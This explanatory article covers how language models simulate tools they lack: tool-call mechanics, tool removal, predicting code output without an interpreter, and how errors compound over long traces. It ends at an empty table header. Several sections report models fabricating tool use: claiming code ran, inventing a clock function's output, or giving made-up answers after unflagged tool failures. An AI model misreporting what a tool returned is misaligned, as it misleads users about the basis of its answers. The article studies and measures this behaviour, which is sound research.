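# When language models simulate tools they have been denied

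## Tools, tool removal and simulated tools

A large language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, computing which token is likely to follow the text so far, called its context. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models learn the quirks of tools by using them, notes that such a model has frozen knowledge, cannot take actions in the real world, and is often unreliable at tasks as simple as adding numbers.

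Developers work around these limits by connecting models to tools such as calculators, code interpreters, search engines and email programs. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the language model, with the model writing the function call and the inputs.

When a tool is missing, the model may report that it cannot continue. It may also write out what the tool would have returned and reason from that text. Text written and used in this way is a simulated tool. Models can do this because of how ordinary tool calls work.

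### How a tool call works

A tool call is a request in the model's output that outside software, called the harness, carries out. The harness also offers the tools, returns the results to the model as text or images, and determines when the session ends.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, an example from *Handle tool calls*, part of the AI developer Anthropic's technical documentation. The harness sends the model the question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name (get_weather), the input "San Francisco, CA" and an identifying code, then stops. The model "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so the harness reads the request, runs the weather program and adds a message to the conversation with the same code and the text "15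 degrees". It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes the answer with "15 degrees" now in its context. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps. The cycle can repeat several times before the model answers.

The hand-over is easier to see in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early system whose model was trained to place tool calls in the middle of a sentence. In a passage about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, the model wrote a calculator request for 400 / 1400 followed by an arrow symbol. At the arrow, the software interrupted generation, ran the calculation and inserted "0.29", and the model then continued with "29%". The rest of the sentence depended on the text after the arrow, whether the software or the model had written it. If the software had not interrupted, the model would presumably have written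 a result itself, because its training examples had one in that position.

### Three ways to lose a tool

A withheld tool is one the model could use in principle but cannot use in a given session. The harness may leave it out, switch it off, or offer it in a broken state, and the model receives different text in each case.

If the harness does not offer a tool, the context need not mention it. OpenAI's software inserts tool descriptions into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, so an empty tool list adds nothing to it. The model can still write something that looks like a tool call, but no software will run it. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models in this situation questions such as the current time in a named place, and some models invented both a clock function and its output.

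Switching a tool off can leave its description in place. OpenAI lets developers restrict calls to a subset of the listed tools without changing the list, and also has a "none" setting that imitates passing no tools. Schick and colleagues instead blocked calls by setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero. Research on mathematical problem-solving often uses this kind of condition. For example, *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) treats the no-tool setting as the special case that disallows code actions, so the model must produce the entire solution in language.

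When a tool is broken, the model makes a proper request and gets back something useless. The harness can flag the failure. In Anthropic's format, the result carries an error marker and a message, such as that the weather service is unavailable, which the model will normally pass on to the user. Unflagged failures are riskier. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that always returned unusable data. They found no dishonest answers when the result had an error status, but up to 45.3% when the status was "ok". Search failures are hard to flag because, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out, a search tool cannot detect that it failed.

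Removing a tool can also change how a model answers questions that don't require it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 general-knowledge questions each, first with no tool and then with a related tool that the question did not need. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when offered a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B hardly changed. The tools in this experiment worked, so it does not directly test the effect of a disabled tool. Still, it gives reason to expect that some models will behave differently depending on whether a withheld tool's description stays in the context. Experimenters who compare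 "with tools" and "without tools" therefore need to report whether the description was still there.

### Computation, information and action

Whether text can replace a tool depends on what the tool provided. Wang and colleagues sort the functions of tools into computation, perception and action. A calculator is used for computation because it transforms the input the model gives it. A clock is used for perception because it brings in outside information, such as the current time. A program that publishes a post is used for action because it changes the website. Many tools have more than one of these functions. A search engine ranks documents by similarity (computation) and fetches them (perception). SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can take the square root of 16 (computation), read names from a table (perception) or insert a new row (action).

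A model can in principle replace a tool's computation with text. Everything the tool needs is already in the context, and the model could write down each step the tool takes, so the limits are length and accuracy. Some tools add little to what the model can already do. Wang and colleagues observe that tools for translation or summarization are mostly neural networks themselves, with limited advantages over the model that would call them.

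A task is computation-bound when the tool only processes information the model already has, and information-bound when the tool supplies information the model lacks. A model can reproduce a fact from its training data, but it cannot work out today's share price or the balance of a particular account by reasoning. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) train image models to write a "self-simulated observation" in place of a withheld call. They find that the same image operation can be computation-bound in one task and information-bound in another, so the distinction applies to tasks rather than tools.

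Describing an action in text does not carry it out. As Anthropic notes, a model can describe sending an email, but only a tool can send it. Actions whose effects stay within the session are a partial exception. If a program saves a file, reads it back and deletes it, and nobody else opens it, a model that tracks the contents accurately can produce the same result without a disk, because the file is just another variable in the computation.

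### A loop, run and traced

Suppose a user wants to know in how many orders four speakers can appear at an event, and how long it would take to rehearse every order at ten minutes each. The model writes a short Python program for the first part:

```
total = 1
for n in [2, 3, 4]:
    total = total * n
print(total)
```

When the model has an interpreter, it puts these four lines into a tool call. The harness runs them and returns "24". The model multiplies by ten and answers 240 minutes, or four hours.

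Without an interpreter, the model can go through the program in its written reasoning, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer (also known as chain of thought):

```
start:   total = 1
pass 1:  n = 2, total = 1 * 2 = 2
pass 2:  n = 3, total = 2 * 3 = 6
pass 3:  n = 4, total = 6 * 4 = 24
printed output: 24
```

It then multiplies by ten as before. The context contains a 24 in both cases, and the rest of the reasoning can be identical.

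An interpreter can run a million passes and still return one line, while a model's written trace gets longer with every pass. Errors in the trace also carry forward. If the model writes 5 instead of 6 on the second pass, it gets 20 on the third and concludes that the rehearsals take 200 minutes, and no error message appears.

### Simulation, recall, guessing and fabrication

The model could have arrived at 24 in other ways, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. These ways differ in how the model produced the output and in how its response describes that output.

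The trace above is simulation. The model followed the steps the tool would have followed on this particular input, then used the resulting output. In recall, the model answers without using the program, from what it learned in training. Many textbooks state that the number of orders for four things is four factorial, which is 24. In guessing, the model gives a plausible value that it has neither worked out nor remembered. A small loop that multiplies small numbers probably prints a small round number, so 24 is a reasonable guess. All three can be honest, provided the model does not misdescribe what it did.

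Fabricated tool use is a claim that a tool ran or returned a value when it did not. For example, the model writes "I ran the code and it printed 24" without running any code. The fault is in the report rather than the arithmetic, so it can accompany any of the other three. A model that traces the loop correctly but presents the result as interpreter output has still fabricated a tool run.

Changing the input is one way to distinguish the cases. If the list contains a 7 instead of the 4, a correct simulation gives 42. A model that was relying on the familiar factorial may well repeat 24, and a guess is unpredictable. Fabrication can be checked against the harness's own log, which shows whether a call ran. The written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model could recall 24 first and then write a trace that leads to it.

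Researchers who grade honesty make similar distinctions. Sethi and colleagues label an answer a fabrication if it presents a value the failed tool did not support, and "hedged" if it gives such a value with a warning that it may be unreliable. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models hold back when they should not act, accepts a response to a failed tool as honest if it clearly labels which parts of the output are unverifiable. By that standard, a simulated result is acceptable if the model labels it as simulated.

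For information tools, the categories overlap. A model that writes out the results a search engine might have shown is simulating the tool's output, but it can only produce their content by recall and guesswork.

### Where the idea came from

The traced loop follows the scratchpad format, which Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced in *Show Your Work* (2021). Language models of the time were poor at predicting a program's output. The researchers attributed this partly to the models having to answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which allows no more computation for a hard program than for an easy one. They trained a model of about 137 billion parameters to write out each line of Python as it executed, followed by the values of the variables. On small artificial programs, accuracy rose from 20% to 41.5%. On human-written programs, with only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad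 model solved 5% of test tasks, compared with 10% for direct prediction. Training on many more programs raised the scratchpad model's score to 26.6%. That best version gave the right output on 46.0% of individual examples but an exactly correct trace on only 41.9%, so some right answers followed wrong traces. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), scratchpads still have two weaknesses. They grow with the computation and become hard to use reliably over long sequences, and they include no check that each state follows correctly from the previous one.

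In December 2022 Jonas Degrave prompted ChatGPT to behave like a Linux terminal, the text window in which users type commands to the operating system. Willison (2022), in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, called the responses "surprisingly realistic". Degrave eventually got replies to network requests addressed to imagined versions of ChatGPT itself. This was not fabricated tool use, because Degrave had asked for an imitation. But while a model can work out what a file contains from the commands that created it, it has no information about what a remote server would reply, and ChatGPT made those replies up just as fluently.

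In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes code to solve a problem and Python tries to run it line by line. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables, and writes what the variables should be next. In one example, the program sets a counter to 0, adds the result of is_sarcastic("you don't say") and then adds 1. Python runs the first and last lines. The function is_sarcastic does not exist, so the model handles that line, judging the phrase sarcastic and setting the counter to 1. Python then adds 1 to get 2. Using OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen for their difficulty, which was 12 percentage points higher than ordinary written reasoning. Li and colleagues found that it needed both real and simulated execution to reach that score. The interpreter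 was available to the model in this method, and the model simulated only the lines that could not be run.

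## Working out what code does without running it

A model's simulation of an interpreter is easy to check. The experimenter gives the model a program and an input, asks for the output, and runs the program to check the answer. The 2021 scratchpad paper did this with models trained for the purpose. Later studies tested general-purpose models the same way, and these have improved a great deal since 2024.

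### Early tests and memorised patterns

In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) tested how well six models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B, could simulate code without an interpreter. The simplest programs were lists of additions, subtractions and assignments. GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B simulated these fairly reliably up to 50 lines, while the three weakest models failed even on short ones. Most errors occurred when a model wrote only the final result instead of a full trace.

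Nested loops were harder. Each extra level adds little text to the program but multiplies the number of steps, from n for one loop to about n² for two and n³ for three. The better models lost the most accuracy once the nesting went deeper than two levels. GPT-4 held up best, but its logs showed that it was guessing the final value of deeply nested programs from the pattern of the code rather than stepping through it. GPT-3.5-Turbo took a similar shortcut with sorting programs. Given a long list, it wrote much less text than for a short one and just output the numbers in order. Every working sorting program returns the same list for a given input, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model simulated the program.

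La Malfa and colleagues tested how much the models relied on familiar programs by slightly altering five textbook algorithms without changing their length or running time. A changed return condition turned the Fibonacci sequence into the less common Padovan sequence. A routine that sorted upwards now sorted downwards, and a test of whether a number is prime now tested the next number. They also replaced the function names so that these would not reveal the algorithm. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B were accurate on the originals and much worse on the variants, apparently because they gave the output of the program they had seen most often in training.

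Prompting the model to simulate each instruction and report the trace after every iteration helped a little on almost all the variants, but it lowered GPT-4's score on nested loops, where the model's pattern-matching had been working well. So faithful simulation is not always the most accurate way for a model to predict the code's output.

### Python that nothing runs

La Malfa and colleagues asked models to simulate code, but a model may also do this unprompted. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, with no interpreter and no request for code. The model wrote Python in 65.0% of its solutions. In the printed examples, it also wrote the code's output itself and continued from there.

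Shao and colleagues did not measure how often these imagined outputs were right, but they called the accuracy relatively high based on a few examples. For the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a program that takes a square root and gave its output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to about 16 digits. When asked for 999 in base six, it wrote a standard repeated-division program and gave the output as 4323, but the right answer is 4343. When asked for 1000 in base six, it correctly gave 4344.

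The final answer only sometimes depended on the imagined output. In the distance problem, the model derived the exact answer, 3√13, by algebra and would have reached it without the decimal. In the base-six problem, it copied 4323 straight into its answer. Precision varies between models. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes a calculation that OpenAI's o3, without code, got right to about eight decimal places, while OLMo 32B went wrong at the fourth.

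Final answers give indirect evidence about whether the unrun code helped. Solutions containing code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. (A table in the same paper puts the second figure at 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the model's overall score of 49.4%.) The model may have written code for problems it was already likely to solve, so Shao and colleagues also made every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%.

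Another experiment weakens the case that simulating code produced the 15-point gain. When the system prompt was replaced with meaningless placeholder Latin, accuracy rose to 68.8%. The model was so sensitive to its prompt that almost any change could have produced a gain that large. The Python opening also lowered the accuracy of other models, from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, and from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

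The paper is best known for a finding about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding correct answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random improved it by 21.4 points, and the share of solutions containing Python rose to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues argue that a quirk of the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and this model already tended to write code. When correct answers were rewarded, the share of solutions containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

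Memorisation is a rival explanation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this kind of training pushes the model towards retrieving stored answers. If so, the model had recalled some of its answers, and the Python it wrote alongside them played no part in producing them.

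The question is open, according to the review. Neither account fully explains the base-six examples. The model got 1000 right after getting 999 wrong, although 999 was the number in the published problem. But when the researchers reworded the question to ask about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model stopped writing code. They suspect that it had seen many worked solutions with code during training and imitated them when a question was phrased similarly.

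### Training on interpreter traces

Researchers often measure this skill with CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. Each function provides two tasks, predicting the output for a given input and finding an input that produces a given output. The benchmark measures this skill only if the model cannot run the code. *Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, working as an agent with tools, solved all 1,600 tasks, each within five minutes.

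Meta trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, directly to work out what code does without running it. *CWM* (2025) argues that language models usually learn code like any other text, and so learn what programs look like rather than what they do. Meta's researchers ran more than 120 million Python functions, recorded the local variables at each line, and trained the model on the recordings. They added traces from programming-contest solutions and from the tests of real software projects.

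Each training example starts with the source code and marks where execution begins. After that, the text alternates between the current variables and the next line to run, with two dots for any value that has not changed. If the loop that multiplied 2, 3 and 4 in the previous section were inside a function, its trace would look roughly like this, leaving out the special separators:

```
variables               next line
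{}                      total = 1
{total: 1}              for n in [2, 3, 4]:
{total: .., n: 2}       total = total * n
{total: 2, n: ..}       for n in [2, 3, 4]:
{total: .., n: 3}       total = total * n
{total: 6, n: ..}       for n in [2, 3, 4]:
{total: .., n: 4}       total = total * n
{total: 24, n: ..}      for n in [2, 3, 4]:
{total: .., n: ..}      print(total)
```

The model learns to predict both columns, so it has to work out which line runs next as well as what that line does. The format leaves out global variables and effects outside the program, such as a change to a file. Meta's team also had another model rewrite about 75 million of the traces in ordinary language. These versions can skip the repetitive parts of a loop.

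The finished model predicted 94.3% of CRUXEval outputs correctly. In one example from Meta's team, it wrote a program for a contest problem, predicted the results of several tests, and then ran the tests with a real tool to compare the actual results with its predictions. The developers had not trained it to do this.

A smaller experiment by Meta, cited in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), isolated the effect of the traces by comparing 8-billion-parameter models trained with and without them. Adding Python traces raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the score went from 18.6% to 18.4% after a further stage of training. But bug-fixing agents can usually run the code they edit, so that test is unlikely to show the benefit of predicting what code does without running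 it.

### Where the simulated trace goes wrong

A written trace lets researchers find the step where a prediction failed. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines Meta's model this way, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per trace. In this format, the model correctly predicted 85.0% of outputs on CRUXEval and 91.4% on programs from HumanEval, another set of short Python functions.

Some traces exceeded the length limit, since even a short program can loop many times. On HumanEval, this happened in 4.1% of cases, nearly as often as a wrong answer (4.5%).

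Strings (pieces of text) caused most of the other failures. They made up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. To check whether strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani built programs that apply one simple function to the result of another, up to five deep. With numbers, lists and other non-string values, the model got all 70 right. With strings, it got 75% right at two functions deep and only 25% at five.

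Compounding errors cannot account for that drop. The model was right 95.3% of the time on individual string functions, so five independent steps should have succeeded about 79% of the time. Rahmani blames the way the model's input is divided into tokens. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not appear in "a-.-.b", and the model failed to find the separator when the program split the text there. Each operation can change how the resulting string is divided, so nested operations produce increasingly unfamiliar input.

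In long runs, the model often lost its place in the program. Rahmani used programs that only shuffled the values of five variables, up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, usually because the model wrote down the wrong next line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time and left only the variables to predict, the model was still 90% accurate at 128 shuffles. A real interpreter always runs the correct next line, so simulation introduces a new kind of error.

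A model that could skip parts of a trace would be less likely to run out of room. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to the commands of a debugger, a program that lets developers pause code and inspect it. The models can skip over a function call or jump to a chosen line, then predict the variables there. The 32-billion-parameter version predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main commands and scored 83.2% on CRUXEval output prediction.

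### Outputs and intermediate values in larger programs

Most tests of this skill use single functions or short fragments, as *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) points out. The October 2026 benchmark in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* uses larger programs and longer runs. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. The rest are textbook algorithms and one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The models had no tools and could not run code.

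Each case pairs a program with two inputs, one of which makes it run for longer, and asks four questions:

- What does the program output on the shorter run?
- What does it output on the longer run?
- What are the values of certain variables partway through a loop on the longer run?
- What are the values of the same variables just after that loop ends?

One case, labelled abc310_e, is a contest program that reads a string of 0s and 1s. It combines the digits in every unbroken stretch of the string from left to right with NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. It then outputs the number of stretches whose final result is 1.

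The program does not examine each stretch separately. It keeps two counts for the stretches ending at the current digit: how many have the value 0 and how many have the value 1. If the next digit is 0, every earlier stretch becomes 1, and the new digit by itself adds one stretch with the value 0. If the next digit is 1, the two counts swap, and the new digit adds one stretch with the value 1. For the shorter input, 00110, this takes five steps:

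| Digit | Stretches with value 0 | Stretches with value 1 | Running total of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The output is 9. The longer input repeats "01" 501 times, so the loop makes 1,002 passes and the program outputs 251,502. In the third question, the program stops after 501 passes, when the total is 63,250 and two other variables are both 500. The fourth question is about the same three variables at the end, when their values are 251,502, 2 and 2.

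A model can answer the second question without working through the loop's 1,002 steps if it notices that repeating "01" k times gives a total of k × (k + 1). Here k is 501, so the total is 501 × 502, or 251,502. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from accuracy whether a model simulated the program, derived a formula or recognised the algorithm.

They tested four models, three of them with written reasoning both on and off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

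| Model and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, on | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| gpt-5.6-sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, on | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| glm-5.3, on | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| qwen3.8-27b, on | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
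| qwen3.8-27b, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning made more difference than the choice of model. Across all four questions, gpt-5.6-sol's score fell from 74.8% to 25.2% when reasoning was turned off, and deepseek-v4-pro's fell from 63.8% to 8.6%. Even the weakest model with reasoning, qwen3.8-27b at 39.4%, beat the strongest without it. The comparison is imperfect because "off" for gpt-5.6-sol meant its provider's minimal setting, and the amount of computation behind each setting is unknown.

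The size of the gap fits the scratchpad researchers' point that a model answering directly has only a fixed number of layers. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that some of those layers go to preparing an answer for use. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the right answer to a short program was detectable in the model's internal state an average of 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could use it.

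The longer runs were clearly harder. The researchers compared 2,397 pairs of answers, each pair about the same Python program given two different inputs. On the longer run, 528 answers went from correct to wrong and 147 went from wrong to correct. The researchers warn that this comparison does not isolate the effect of run length, because a different input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers or lead to a longer answer. In a follow-up analysis that adjusted for the program, the model and the type of question, they found no evidence that errors rose with the total amount of data the program had to keep track of.

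The questions about variables have a similar complication, because they use a modified program and require a structured answer in which several values must all be right. That alone may explain why models scored lower on them. Or models may often find the final output by a shortcut that does not give them the other variables. In abc310_e, for example, the formula gives the total but not the other two variables.

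Every model failed nearly all the NetworkX cases. These cases run network simplex, a routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, on 30 different networks. With reasoning on, gpt-5.6-sol got 6 of 120 answers right and none of the 60 about variables. The other six settings got none right. One routine cannot represent library code in general, but these scores show that a model that does well on contest programs can do much worse on other software.

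The researchers wrote new inputs, but the programs and algorithms are public, and the researchers could not measure how familiar the models were with them. They also kept only one answer per question, so the scores do not show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. The scores apply to these four models, and newer ones may do better.

### Reading a repository without running it

In real software, a prediction can also fail because the model has not seen the relevant code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave agents access to whole repositories but did not let them run the code or its tests. The agents could open and search files, taking up to 100 steps. They could also write and run small Python scripts to check general features of the language, so the interpreter was only partly withheld.

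The main task was to compare two patches, or proposed code changes, and decide whether they would pass and fail the same tests. In one example from Django, a framework for building websites, both patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year before 1000. The first called a function named format, and the second used different Python syntax. An agent reasoning freely assumed that format was Python's built-in function, worked out that both patches would print "76" for the year 476, and judged them equivalent. But the Django file defines its own format function, which expects a full date, so the first patch would have crashed.

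The agent had simulated a function correctly, but the code would call a different one. In the terms of the previous section, the task was partly information-bound, because careful tracing could not help until the agent had looked up which function would be called.

Ugare and Chandra's method, semi-formal reasoning, makes this kind of assumption harder. The prompt contains a template in which the agent first states what each patch changes and what the tests check. For every test, the agent then traces the code under each patch and states whether the test will pass or fail. If the outcomes differ, it has to name a test that shows the difference. It writes its conclusion last. In the Django case, filling in the template led the agent to search for the definition of `format` and find the mistake.

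On 170 pairs of patches that Ugare and Chandra had chosen for their difficulty, the template raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent took about 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the improvement came on pairs that were equivalent, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On the other pairs, it rose from 78.6% to 82.9%.

They then tried 200 patches that another AI agent had written for real bugs, comparing each with the known correct fix. Opus 4.5 with the template was right 93.0% of the time. Without the template, it was right 87.0% of the time when it could explore the repository and 87.5% when it received the full text of the changed files and answered in one go. Exploring the repository helped Opus 4.5 only when the template made it do so systematically. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the template raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.5%.

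These percentages are not comparable with those for exact outputs, because guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions. The bugs come from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data, although that would affect results both with and without the template. Ugare and Chandra suggest using such verdicts instead of test runs when training coding models, which would avoid the need to set up and run each project. At 93% accuracy, about one verdict in fourteen would be wrong.

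The remaining mistakes on the real patches were of three main kinds. Sometimes the agent did not follow the code all the way through, despite the template. Sometimes it noticed a real difference between the patches and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. And when the code called a function from an outside library whose source was not available, the agent guessed from the name what the function did.

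## How long a simulated computation stays correct

Each line of a written trace uses the values on the lines before it, so one wrong value usually makes the rest wrong. A model that executes almost every line correctly can therefore fail on a long program. A short calculation gives a first estimate of how long a trace can get before it probably contains an error.

### Small errors over many steps

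Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that its errors on different steps are independent, and that it never corrects one. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a computation of 196 steps comes out right with probability 0.99¹⁹⁶, or about 14%. (An experiment described below has exactly 196 steps.)

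A run is as likely to fail as to succeed when pⁿ = 0.5, so its length is n = ln 0.5 / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the horizon length. A different success rate can replace the 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 196 steps | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 14 |
| 99% | 14% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 6,931 |

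Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete about ten times as many steps before it is likely to make an error. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made up of short tasks can hide large improvements.

### Voting on each step

A model can also work out each step three times and keep the answer that at least two attempts agree on. If each attempt is wrong 1% of the time, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, which is 0.000297, and all three are wrong with probability 0.000001. The error per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%. The chance of getting all 196 steps right rises from 14% to about 94%, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which wrong attempts at a step always give the same wrong answer. If all three answers differ,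 there is no majority and the model can try again.

The vote has to happen at every step. If the model instead does the whole 196-step computation three times, each run is right only 14% of the time, and at least two of the three are right about 5% of the time. With many more runs, which take much more computation, the right answer might still be the most common one, because wrong runs tend to give different answers.

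### When errors are not independent

The calculation can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose a model traces 90% of programs perfectly but gets each step of the rest right only 90% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 196 steps correctly on about 90% of programs, not the 14% the calculation gives. Voting barely helps here, because the difficult programs still fail more than 99% of the time.

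Voting also fails when a model makes the same mistake on every attempt. When given a slightly altered version of a textbook algorithm, GPT-4 and other models in the previous section tended to give the output of the original. Such a model would probably give the same wrong answer on all three attempts. If a model errs on 1% of steps and half of those errors are of this kind, voting leaves an error rate of at least 0.5% per step, and the chance of getting all 196 steps right is at most 37%.

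One step can also make the next one harder. Meta's Code World Model, for example, failed on nested string functions far more often than its accuracy on single ones would predict. But pⁿ underestimates the chance of a correct result when errors turn out to be harmless, because the program may overwrite a wrong value before using it, or the model may notice the mistake and go back.

### A long addition

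Sinha and colleagues measured how long models stay correct on a task where every step is easy. To test execution separately from planning and knowledge, they supplied the plan and the knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. If "apple" were 40 and "chair" were −15, the model should answer 40 after the first word and 25 after the second.

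The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an unbroken run of correct answers fall below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns.

The models became less accurate as the conversation went on, even though an old error did not automatically count against later turns. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong. The growing length of the context may have caused the decline. The models may also have been imitating their own mistakes, since they had learned to produce whatever text is likely to come next, and an error is more likely after a series of errors.

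To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length mattered, while very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy on turn 100 fell for the large models too. The researchers call this self-conditioning. When a model simulates a tool, an early mistake in the trace therefore leaves a wrong value in place and also makes further mistakes more likely.

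Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were as accurate on turn 100 when their earlier answers were all wrong as when they were correct. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that do not reason, removing earlier turns from the context also helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from leading to new ones.

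A different experiment put all the words into one turn and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models managed more than six words. With it, the 2025 versions of the leading models differed widely:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

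Under the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to one in 540. These rates would not apply to every program. The researchers acknowledge that a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups, whereas most loops need the result of one pass before starting the next.

### A Boolean circuit, with and without an interpreter

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how well current models handle longer computations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports the less encouraging results. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The paper's task uses randomly generated circuits, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

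A circuit here is a list of terms. Each term has its own on/off switch and uses three of twelve data bits. A term equals 1 if its switch is on and all three of its bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, which is the same as adding the terms in GF(2), where 1 + 1 = 0. The model sees the terms at the start of the list, and the number of terms it sees is called the depth. It also sees 32 examples of inputs and outputs. In every example, the next term is switched on and all the terms after it are off. The model has to name the three bits that the next term uses. There are 220 possible combinations, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

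The solution is mechanical. For each example, the model counts how many of the known terms equal 1 and flips the output if that count is odd. The result is the value of the unknown term. When that value is 1, all three of the term's bits must be 1 in that example, which rules out some of the twelve candidates.

At depth 127, about 64 of the known terms are switched on in each example, or roughly 2,000 to evaluate across the 32 examples. A single error changes whether the count is odd or even, which gives the wrong value for that example. Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort, first without tools and then with their providers' code interpreters.

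| Depth | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, interpreter | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
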